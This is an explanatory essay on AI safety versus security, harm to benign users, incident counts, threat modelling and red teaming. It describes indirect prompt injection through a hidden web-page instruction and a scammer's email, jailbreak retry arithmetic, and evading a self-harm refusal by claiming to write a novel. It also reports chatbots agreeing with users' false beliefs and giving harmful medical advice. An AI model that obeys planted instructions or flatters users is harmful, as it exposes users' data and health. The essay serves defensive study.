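# Harm from benign users and the safety–security distinction for AI systems

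## Safety, security and the user who means no harm

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against unintended harm and "security" to mean protection against deliberate harm. A railing around a factory machine is a safety measure, and a lock on the factory gate is a security measure. The distinction matters for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) because many of the methods for finding its dangers come from computer security and begin by imagining an attacker. But many people are harmed by these systems, or do harm with them, without attacking anything. They may believe a wrong answer to a medical question, come to rely on a chatbot for company or judgement, or lose a folder of files after giving a software agent an ordinary instruction.

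The person in each of these cases is a benign user, someone who uses an AI system without intending to cause harm or defeat its safeguards. An adversary deliberately seeks an outcome that the system's designers want to prevent, and adapts to their defences.

### Where engineers draw the line

In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for operating them, while security means screening passengers and cargo, strengthening cockpit doors and putting police on board. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and points out that the two kinds of work need different experts and resources. It also describes a gap left by this division. Makers of medical devices already worked under a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance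 telling them to consider cybersecurity. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so American officials discussing nuclear cooperation had to specify which one they meant.

Intent usually separates AI safety from AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper explains the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message.

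Noise on the line may flip some bits. To detect this, Alice runs her message m through a cyclic redundancy check, a public formula that reduces a message to a short number, and sends the result, S = CRC(m), with the message. Bob receives some message m′, applies the same formula and compares CRC(m′) with S. If the two differ, something damaged the message on the way. With a 32-bit check, random garbling goes undetected about once in four billion times.

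The same check does not protect against Eve, who intercepts the message and wants Bob to read something else. She writes her own text, computes its checksum with the same public formula and sends both, so Bob's comparison succeeds. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but without k she cannot compute the matching S.

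An authentication code also catches accidental damage, but defending against attackers does not prevent every accident. Both codes establish only that Bob has the message Alice sent. If Alice, in good faith, wrote down the wrong dose of a medicine, both checks pass and Bob takes the wrong dose. Much of the harm to benign users similarly comes from systems that are intact and have not been tampered with, but whose content is wrong or unsuitable for the person reading it.

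The two fields also measure success differently. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker might be able to trigger a fault every time, even if ordinary use triggers it only once in a million times. Safety work therefore tends to focus on average harm, and security work on the worst case. If L(θ, x) is the harm done when a system with design θ receives input x, the safety engineer looks for the θ that minimises the expected harm, E[L(θ, x)], over the inputs people ordinarily send, while the security engineer looks for the θ that minimises the largest value of L(θ, x) over all the inputs an attacker could devise.

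A content filter that a determined attacker can get round may still do very well by safety engineering standards, even though it does badly by security standards. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation set on strong adversarial defences might neglect easy measures like this, even where they would make accidents less likely. The averaging approach works best when the mix of inputs stays fairly stable, but people who talk to a chatbot every day change what they ask it and how far they trust the replies.

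### Rival meanings of "AI safety"

Not all writers on AI follow the engineers' usage. Lin and colleagues want "AI safety" to mean only protection against unintended harm. This narrow sense has a precedent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems and treated security as a neighbouring field.

A much wider sense of "AI safety" is now common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers malicious use (crime, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions, and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy. Stamos (2026), in the Stanford lecture slides *AI Safety Part I*, likewise uses AI safety as the umbrella term for all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm, whether through accidents or deliberate misuse. Official names have also changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became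 the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Stamos reads as a turn towards national security.

In product work, "safety" often refers to harmful content, whatever its cause. Microsoft's published rules for sorting reports of flaws in its AI systems separate security vulnerabilities from "content-related issues", such as hate speech, sexual content or text that encourages self-harm. Security vulnerabilities get a severity rating. For example, a hidden instruction that lets an attacker steal another user's data without a single click is rated critical. Content-related issues get no severity rating and are classed only as in or out of scope for investigation. Microsoft says that such content may come from malfunction or malicious use, so intent does not determine a report's category.

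A fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice with a commercial speech generator and talks an employee into sending money intends harm, so the test of intent makes this a security matter. Qi and colleagues instead use "safety" for harm that a system does to the outside world and "security" for harm that outsiders do to the system. Their test makes the fraud a safety matter, because the speech generator worked as designed and nobody attacked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would place the fraud in its chapter on malicious use, and so under "AI safety" in the wide sense. In Microsoft's scheme it would most naturally be a content issue.

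Such disagreements matter because, as Stamos's slides suggest, nobody is looking after some kinds of harm. One slide compares leading risk frameworks by whether they cover existential, operational, misuse and societal problems, with accidents counted as operational. Stamos marks the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as covering deliberate misuse and the dangers of highly autonomous systems, but not accidents. Those frameworks are meant for extreme risks, and the companies also do other safety work, which may cover accidents.

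Developers can neglect security too. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of security problems in AI. A company may use the word "safety" often and still neglect either safety or security.

### Benign users and borderline ones

Harm involving benign users comes in three main kinds. The first is bad advice. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who relies on false medical information that a language model produced because of limits in its training data. They call this misuse "in a safety context" and contrast it with an attacker manipulating a model into writing malicious code. "Misuse" is an odd word for what the user did, since they only asked a question and believed the answer.

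Dependence builds up over time and can do so without any single wrong answer. A user relies on a chatbot for more of their judgements, or spends more of the day with it, until their skills or other relationships weaken, or they become more convinced of a false belief because the chatbot keeps agreeing with it.

Accidental misuse occurs when someone who means no harm uses a system in a way its designers did not intend. Qi and colleagues say that safe operation requires people not to apply a model to tasks for which it is not qualified and not to rely on it too heavily. They place much of the responsibility on the provider, who has to document what a model is for and explain its limits clearly, because many ordinary users do not know them. For example, a Canadian lawyer cited invented cases in a divorce matter and then said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up.

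The kinds overlap in her case, since the chatbot gave bad advice and the lawyer used it professionally without checking it. Microsoft's list of content issues has no obvious category for the chatbot's bad advice. Its entry for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive", and a chatbot's mistaken answer to a sincere question involves no such intent. Microsoft describes the list as incomplete and open to change.

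A benign user intends neither to cause harm nor to defeat safeguards, but some people meet only one of these conditions. Qi and colleagues note that casual users sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users provoked it into posting offensive messages. Someone who tries a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) just to see what will happen also means no harm, but uses an attacker's techniques and may publish the result for others to copy.

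A person in distress may do the same thing for a different reason. Suppose that a chatbot declines to answer a question about self-harm, and the user tries again, saying that the question is research for a novel. That user has deliberately defeated a safeguard, so they don't meet the definition of a benign user. If they keep trying and change their approach after each refusal, they fit the definition of an adversary quite well. But the user is the likely victim, and a defence that only blocks the request or closes the account may work as designed without preventing the harm.

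Then there is the voice-cloning fraudster, who means harm and has no need to defeat anything.

Companies that build and deploy AI also differ in their degree of intent, which Hoffmann (2025) describes as a spectrum in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She places developers who neglect to think about consequences, and others who recklessly disregard easily foreseeable harm, between unforeseeable accidents and deliberate wrongdoing. The legal concept of foreseeable misuse, meaning use that a maker did not intend but should have expected, covers some of these cases. Red teaming, a testing practice that began as playing the part of an attacker, now often includes other kinds of probing, and Microsoft notes in its guidance on evaluations that both benign and adversarial use can produce harmful output.

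Systems-safety engineers avoid the difficulty by starting from outcomes. They define a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a patient's death, and a hazard as a state of the system that, together with certain conditions around it, leads to a loss. For example, a chatbot that gives confident dosages without knowing what else the patient takes is a hazard. Neither definition refers to anyone's intentions, and Nancy Leveson's STAMP, the best-known accident model of this school, builds on both.

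### How much recorded harm involves no attacker

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count for generative systems in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They merged two public collections of incident reports, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and manually selected the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the set, coded the rest separately, and met to settle every disagreement. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded an owner to put down a dog, they assumed that the decision was mistaken and had badly hurt the owner.

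Of the 499 incidents, 301 (60 per cent) involved a failure in how somebody used the system, but most of those failures were not user error.

| Failure in use | Incidents | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Somebody uses AI to harm others, for instance by fraud, disinformation or sexual deepfakes |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | AI output turns up where people expected human skill or labour |
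| Improper use | 23 | A user fails to check output properly in a task that calls for professional training or industry standards |
| Contested use | 7 | It is unclear whether anyone used AI, as in false accusations of cheating |

The rows add up to 308 because some incidents have more than one label. Malicious use accounts for about two-thirds of the 301 use-related incidents. Not all of the other 103 involve innocent users, since the second row includes students who cheated. Improper use, the closest match to accidental misuse, accounts for fewer than one in twenty incidents across the whole set.

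The picture changes if we ask whether an attacker took part at all. Of the 499 incidents, 198 were malicious, which leaves 301, coincidentally the same number as before. In 19 incidents the system gave way to adversarial prompting, and some of those may already be among the 198. So between 57 and 60 per cent of the incidents involved neither a malicious user nor a hostile prompt. This category is still much broader than harm through benign users, because it includes many of the 86 incidents about how companies gathered and used data, such as scraping artists' work from the internet, which can happen without any user doing anything.

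Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake or an editor overwhelmed by machine-written submissions. When the harm fell on people who dealt with the system directly, the failure that Li and colleagues found most often was hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. They recorded it in 56 incidents. When invented cases reach a court, they consider both hallucination and improper use necessary to the harm, so either a more reliable model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented it.

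Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but causes harm because of where it is deployed. For example, Starbucks introduced software that matched staff shifts to predicted customer traffic, which left employees with short notice and wildly varying hours. Hoffmann argues that security practice can reduce misuse and attacks but does nothing about integration harm.

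She tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents were unintentional, and AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases somebody clearly meant harm, but she could not establish whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. She counted incidents as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which raises the unintentional share. Her choice of sample also affects the balance, because it covers AI of every kind, including driver-assistance systems and facial recognition, and deepfakes do not dominate it as they do the generative set.

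The database's own figures are close to hers, with 560 incidents unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 neither. The unintentional share may be shrinking. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to label the same reports, shows the proportion of deliberate harm rising every year from 2021 to 2025, while generators of video, voice and images came to account for about half of all reported incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on such labels that covered only ten incidents. On questions of cause, which include intent, all eight models tested agreed with the experts' consensus better than the two experts had agreed with each other.

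A little over half of recorded incidents involve no attacker, but this is not a reliable estimate of the true proportion. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and over-represents incidents that attract attention. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be over-reported, and unsanctioned use of AI at work or in universities to go unreported because people hide it.

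These biases most affect the data on harm to benign users. Dependence, for example, doesn't happen on a particular date. Li and colleagues recorded one case each of over-reliance and addiction in 499 incidents. They warn that slow harms, such as weakened critical thinking and isolation, may fall largely on users, and that their method is unlikely to detect them. For the same reason, Hoffmann leaves out the effects that over-reliance has on education and that AI companions have on human relationships. Damage by software agents is nearly as hard to find in the older data, where only three of the 499 incidents involved a system that produced code.

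## How threat modelling and red teaming treat a user with no hostile aim

Incident records miss much of the harm to benign users, so developers have to look for it before release. Many use two methods from computer security. In threat modelling, engineers write down who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and can do, and where the system is exposed. In red teaming, testers originally played that attacker. Some companies now apply both methods to users who mean no harm, but engineers and testers use the attacker's goal to direct much of the work, and these users have no such goal.

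### Threat modelling a chatbot, step by step

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that can search the web and remembers what each user has told it. A thief publishes a web page with hidden text instructing any chatbot that reads it to send him the user's personal details. Security engineers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Meanwhile, a man with a sore back asks the chatbot which painkiller to buy. He takes a blood thinner but doesn't think to mention it. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners.

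The engineers first list their assets, the things they want to protect. For ordinary software these are mostly data and credentials. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide on the company's security blog, adds users' safety and their trust in the system's output. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness. This step works equally well without an attacker, since the engineers can list the man's health beside his personal details.

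Next, the engineers describe the adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) explains that security teams set out the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers, or types of attacker, so that they can concentrate on the weaknesses those attackers would probably use. The thief wants personal details, knows that the chatbot reads web pages, and can publish one himself. These facts narrow the search. The engineers can start from the details he wants and work backwards through every route the data could take out of the system.

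The man with the sore back wants a painkiller and isn't trying to cause a bleed, so engineers can't predict how he might cause one by asking what he would do next. They can only describe his circumstances, such as what people like him ask, what they leave out and how much they trust the answer. Microsoft lists three common patterns of accidental misuse: users overestimate the system's intelligence, apply its output outside the context it was designed for, or accept mistakes that the design makes hard to spot. Because millions of people share these habits, the list isn't enough to decide which conversations to test, and engineers also need evidence of how people use the chatbot.

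Security guidance covered accidents long before chatbots. NIST SP 800-30, a guide to risk assessment from the US standards agency, sorts the sources of threats into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, assessors describe adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, while the accidental category consists of errors by users. But the man asked a sensible question and followed the answer, which is not really a user error. Structural threats include software failure, but a chatbot that ran exactly as built probably hasn't failed in that sense.

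The engineers then look for points of exposure. Microsoft advises treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk, which leads them to the thief's web page. In the man's case, the outside data is his own question, and its only flaw is an omission. The harm happens at another boundary, where he reads the answer and goes to the pharmacy, which a data-flow diagram would normally not show because it stops at the screen.

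The thief exploits the fact that language models struggle to tell instructions from data, which an engineer can demonstrate by building a similar page. In the other conversation, the chatbot didn't ask what else the man was taking. Engineers may disagree about whether that is a weakness, because the same answer would suit most people with a sore back.

The engineers can also work out the impact from the thief's goal. The impact on the man depends on his age, the dose, how long he takes the tablets and whether a pharmacist stops him. To estimate it, the engineers need medical advice and some idea of how many users take blood thinners.

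Teams have traditionally multiplied a risk's impact by its likelihood to set priorities. Microsoft says this doesn't work for systems with very many users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking risks by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. But the multiplication works if engineers also count the interactions. Ranking by impact alone would also put slightly bad advice given to millions of people below one severe injury, even though the advice may do more harm in total.

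Finally, the engineers choose a fix. Marking web text as untrusted and limiting which sites the chatbot can read would hinder the thief but not help the man. Some of Microsoft's other suggestions, such as requiring a person to approve irreversible actions, limit damage whether or not anyone intended it, but they help most when a system acts on a user's behalf. The man needed the chatbot to ask about his other medicines. Refusing to discuss painkillers would have prevented the bad advice, but he might have bought ibuprofen anyway.

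Monitoring after release has a similar limit. The man's conversation looks like thousands of others, so a tool that searches for unusual behaviour has no basis for flagging it. He can't report the problem either, because he doesn't know about it.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a page of guidance for engineers, lists overreliance and harm from persuasive wrong answers among the problems to address. It also recommends signalling uncertainty in tools that support important decisions. But its instruction for the modelling itself is that organisations map misuse scenarios "based on adversarial intent". A team that followed this literally would leave out users with no hostile aim.

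### The arithmetic of attack and ordinary use

Some invented figures show why testers can easily overlook a failure that harms many people.

An attacker often needs only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1−(1−p)^k. A jailbreak that works 2 per cent of the time will probably fail on a single try, but the probability that at least one of 100 tries will succeed is 1−0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures.

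For ordinary use, the expected number of people hurt is the more helpful measure. It equals N·p·h, where N is the number of conversations, p is the failure rate averaged over whatever people ask, and h is the chance that a failure hurts someone. Suppose the chatbot has 20 million conversations a day, misses a dangerous drug interaction in one of every 100,000, and hurts someone in one of every 50 of those cases. The expected number is 20,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02, which is four people a day, or about 1,460 a year. The failures don't have to be independent, because the long-run average is the same even if they come in clusters, for instance after a faulty update.

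Suppose a tester has time for 100 conversations. If she tries the jailbreak, she'll probably succeed and have something to report. If she asks ordinary health questions instead, her chance of seeing at least one missed drug interaction is 1−0.99999^100, or about 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need about 300,000 conversations. She would also have to recognise the failure, and a wrong answer about medicines can look just like a right one. A tester whose employer counts successful attacks therefore has good reason to spend her time on jailbreaks.

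A partial fix also has a different value under each formula. If the engineers halve the jailbreak's success rate to 1 per cent, an attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and doubling the tries to 200 brings the chance back to 87 per cent. Halving the rate of missed interactions spares two people every day.

A partial fix can still be worthwhile if it makes attackers give up. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of operational cybersecurity as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain. It adds that regulation can help by setting clear consequences that deter attackers. Neither kind of deterrence works on the man with the sore back, because he isn't attempting an attack.

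None of this proves that accidents do more damage than attacks. N·p·h gives the number of people hurt but not how badly they are hurt, and a single successful attack can expose the data of everyone who uses a system. Both p and h are also hard to measure, because experts would have to check a very large sample of real conversations for p, and somebody would have to find out what users did afterwards for h.

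### Microsoft's red team and the benign actor

Bullwinkel and the other authors of that paper belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In 2021 it worked mainly on the security of applications, and since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content as well. It describes its findings with an ontology, a fixed set of headings, which has five parts:

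- The **system** is the model or application under test.
- The **actor** is the person whom the testers imitate.
- The **tactics, techniques and procedures** are the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps for reproducing it.
- The **weakness** is whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- The **impact** is what happens as a result, such as a data theft or a harmful reply.

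In the team's own example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant that summarises the recipient's mail, and the assistant then shows the recipient a malicious link. The scammer is the actor and the hidden instruction is the technique. The weakness is the same one the thief exploited, and the impact might be stolen data or malware on the recipient's computer.

The actor can also be benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the framework doesn't assume adversarial intent and that they imitate ordinary users who run into failures by accident. They consider the same harmful content "probably worse" when a benign user triggers it inadvertently than when an adversary extracts it. They criticise most AI safety research for concentrating on attacks and defences that assume a hostile user.

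They don't explain why it is worse, but there are good reasons to agree when the reader is the person harmed. Someone asking for help with homework doesn't expect a hateful reply, unlike someone who worked hard to obtain one. Many more people will also see the content if ordinary questions produce it. The judgement is less convincing for content that is dangerous to other people. Instructions for making a poison are more worrying when someone deliberately sought them than when a user came across them by chance and closed the window.

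Two of the paper's five case studies have a benign actor. In one, the team tested how a chatbot responds to people in distress. In multi-turn conversations, testers played people such as someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to harm themselves. The team was also writing guidelines for such tests with researchers and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity. The paper doesn't report how the chatbot performed.

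The team filed this test under two tactics, "ML Model Access" and "Defense Evasion". The first meant little more here than opening a conversation, and the technique for the second was role-playing. Microsoft takes its tactics, where possible, from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, and from ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI.

In computer security, defence evasion means avoiding detection or getting past protective measures, for example by switching off antivirus software. But someone who tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves isn't evading anything. The company wants its safeguards to detect this person, and the danger is that they won't, or that the chatbot will then reply badly. A user who pretends to be writing a novel after a refusal could fairly be described as evading the safeguards, but in its account of the procedure, the team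 mentions only users who express depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm.

The label may refer to the testers, who really were playing a role. When a tester imitates a scammer, it doesn't matter which of them the label describes, because both are trying to make the safeguards fail. But a tester who imitates a person in distress is looking for a failure, while a person actually in distress is looking for help, and the borrowed categories cannot record this difference.

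The tactic labels didn't stop Microsoft's red team from running the test involving a distressed user, so their mismatch with such a user shouldn't be exaggerated. It could matter more when other people use the records, because the red team only identifies risks and product teams design the fixes. An engineer who reads "Defense Evasion" may try to make a safeguard harder to bypass, when the user needed a kinder reply or the number of a crisis line. Anyone counting findings by tactic would also group distressed users with people attempting jailbreaks.

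The other benign case concerned gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that described people without specifying gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", and sent each prompt 50 times. They then labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. The paper shows four of the images but gives no totals. The team listed "ML Model Access" as the only tactic for this case, which suits an average user who only asks for a picture.

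This test differs from a search for a successful attack because no single image is a failure. A picture of a male boss is fine by itself, and the bias appears only in the proportions. If a generator showed men and women equally often, a batch of 50 images would contain between 18 and 32 men about 97 per cent of the time, so a batch with 45 men would be strong evidence of bias. Testers could therefore detect a strong bias in 50 tries, because it affects a large share of the images, but 50 tries would be almost useless for finding the one-in-100,000 drug error.

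Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content is harder to assess than a conventional security flaw, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade by severity. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it happened, or whether everyone would agree that the reply is harmful. The team's open-source tool, PyRIT, helps with measuring frequency because it can send large numbers of prompts and score the replies. It also includes ready-made strategies for attacking a model. The team finds that language models are good at simple scoring tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Researchers have also begun to automate the search for benign instructions that lead software agents to do damage.

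### Whether red teaming needs an adversary

Not everyone would call the gender-bias test red teaming. Sinha and colleagues call emulating adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming". They want AI red teams to see their work as a branch of the older practice of red teaming in cybersecurity.

One reason Sinha and colleagues give is that attackers choose the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI model or in the software around it. Testers who examine only the model will miss some of these weaknesses. A system can also be vulnerable even if each of its parts is safe and secure. For this point they cite a security version of STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's accident model. They also argue that because red teaming is expensive, testers should concentrate on weaknesses that real attackers are likely to exploit. They cite critics who say jailbreak research often ignores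 whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

Cybersecurity also has practices that AI red teams lack. Before a test, the red team and its client agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the threat model and the legal protections. Afterwards, established procedures govern who learns about a flaw and when. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, in which none of the AI papers reported a pre-test preparation stage or a stage of scanning for weaknesses, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.

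These are strong arguments about attackers, but Sinha and colleagues also accept that AI systems can damage users' mental health, and that traditional cyber red teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations. They sensibly advise teams that test for psychosocial harm to consult psychologists or sociologists, avoid exposing testers to disturbing material and offer testers recovery services, but they don't specify whom the tester should imitate. A bereaved person who talks to a chatbot every night isn't an adversary, and ranking risks by their "likelihood of exploitation", as they recommend, doesn't help when nobody is exploiting anything. Two of their technical suggestions, randomised testing and new methods for finding rare failures, would suit benign users better.

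Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want to make red teaming much broader. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, they argue that it began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a search for flaws in models. They want red teams to ask what the developers did or didn't do that could make the system fail in real conditions. Red teams would start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired.

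In the scheme Majumdar and colleagues propose, the red team would challenge the designers' assumptions about users at the design stage and consider how people might come to rely on the system too much. After deployment, it would look at benign and adversarial behaviour that could lead to harm. They also want tests to cover second-order effects, such as gradual changes in how users behave, which single questions and answers can't reveal. They draw on systems theory, including Leveson's work.

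The history they tell supports both sides. In the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy, and in American exercises during the Cold War the red team played the Soviet Union. Sinha and colleagues have this kind of adversary in mind. But after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions, and the US Army later began to train officers to do the same. A test of the chatbot's advice on painkillers belongs to this second tradition, because it challenges the assumption that users will mention their other medicines or check with a pharmacist.

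The broader view's main weakness is that it is still a proposal. Majumdar and colleagues offer many questions for red teams but no trial showing that teams who ask them find more problems. They concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI and that their scheme would be difficult to coordinate. The broader view also makes it easier for a company to say it has red-teamed a product after examining only a small part of the risk.

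That worry goes back to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. The question was topical because a 2023 US executive order had mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it broadly enough to include unforeseen behaviour and limitations as well as misuse. The researchers examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers.

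A review of six red-teaming exercises found no agreement on what red teaming covered, who should do it or what developers should report. Developers often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping for a variety of findings. But some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdworkers and volunteers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while testing in two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. All six exercises uncovered problems, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

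Feffer and colleagues saw value in red teaming but objected to treating it as an answer to every risk. Their criticism applies especially to benign users, because a tester with 50 minutes can try dozens of jailbreaks but can't discover what a chatbot does to someone who consults it every day for a year. Under Sinha and colleagues' narrow definition of red teaming, a company needs separate tests for such users. Under the broad definition, it can include them in its red teaming, but outsiders won't know how much attention they received unless the company says which actors its testers imitated and for how long.

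### What testers look for, and what they are told to look for

Interviews with practitioners suggest that benign users receive little attention. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. Twenty saw the task as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for attacks that work, and they judged their results mainly by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they had covered. Nineteen worked only with single exchanges, although participants said effective testing should also cover longer conversations. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, so the findings may not hold for the large developers' own teams.

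Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, many of them at technology companies. Few had used any research on users to decide which harms to test for. One company recruited users for its tests, but chose particularly aggressive ones and had them act as attackers. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers, including teenagers, people who easily believe others and "only consumers" of an e-commerce site. Ren and colleagues also point out that threat models become harder to build once they include non-malicious users, because the system's output depends so much on context.

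Even testers who care about ordinary users have to work from instructions, which affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into categories.

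The experiment started with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of harm (to autonomy, the body or the mind) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one asked about making the poison ricin. An attacking model produced 100 prompts from each set and improved them by trial and error against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After some technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

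| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four features had statistically significant effects. As the instructions became more specific, success fell for harm to autonomy and to the body, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The researchers suggest that naming ricin triggers refusals in a well-guarded model, whereas a broader request may not. Changing the kind of harm typically multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

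The evidence is strongest for detail, because the researchers assigned the level of detail themselves. They did not assign length, examples or definitions independently. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets, so other differences between those sets may explain part of the effect. The results also depend on a single scoring model's judgement.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision, because the instructions limit which harms testers can find. If testers find few harms of some kind, the cause may be the instructions as much as the model, and an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. The researchers therefore want developers to publish or at least describe their instructions along with their results.

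The same reasoning should apply to benign users. Testers whose instructions say only to make a model misbehave have no reason to ask a sincere question about a sore back. But the study doesn't measure this, because it used a model to generate every prompt, with the aim of making another model produce harmful content. Even the 22.7 per cent success rate for the most specific psychological harms measures how often such attacks succeeded, not how often a chatbot harms a troubled person who talks to it sincerely. To estimate that, researchers would need instructions that describe ordinary users and what they want, and a way to judge the replies by their effect on the person who asked.

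## Bad advice from a model that tests well

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when ordinary people ask chatbots for advice, often about health. Language models pass medical exams and name a relevant illness in nearly every written case, yet people who consult them may do no better than people who search the web. The outcome depends on the user as well as the model's medical knowledge, because the user has to describe the problem and then decide what to do.

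### From a sincere question to a harmful decision

The man with the sore back didn't mention his blood thinner because he saw no connection to his back. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 people who took health questions to chatbots were anxious about omitting a key detail. Some users play down a symptom or describe it in a misleading way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague concern and a description a clinician could work with.

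The model then answers the question it received. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on seeking care, gives the example of a user who types only "I feel dizzy." If one side of the user's body is also weak, this is an emergency. If the user skipped a meal and soon recovered, self-care advice may be enough. No single answer suits both cases, so the chatbot needs to ask for more details.

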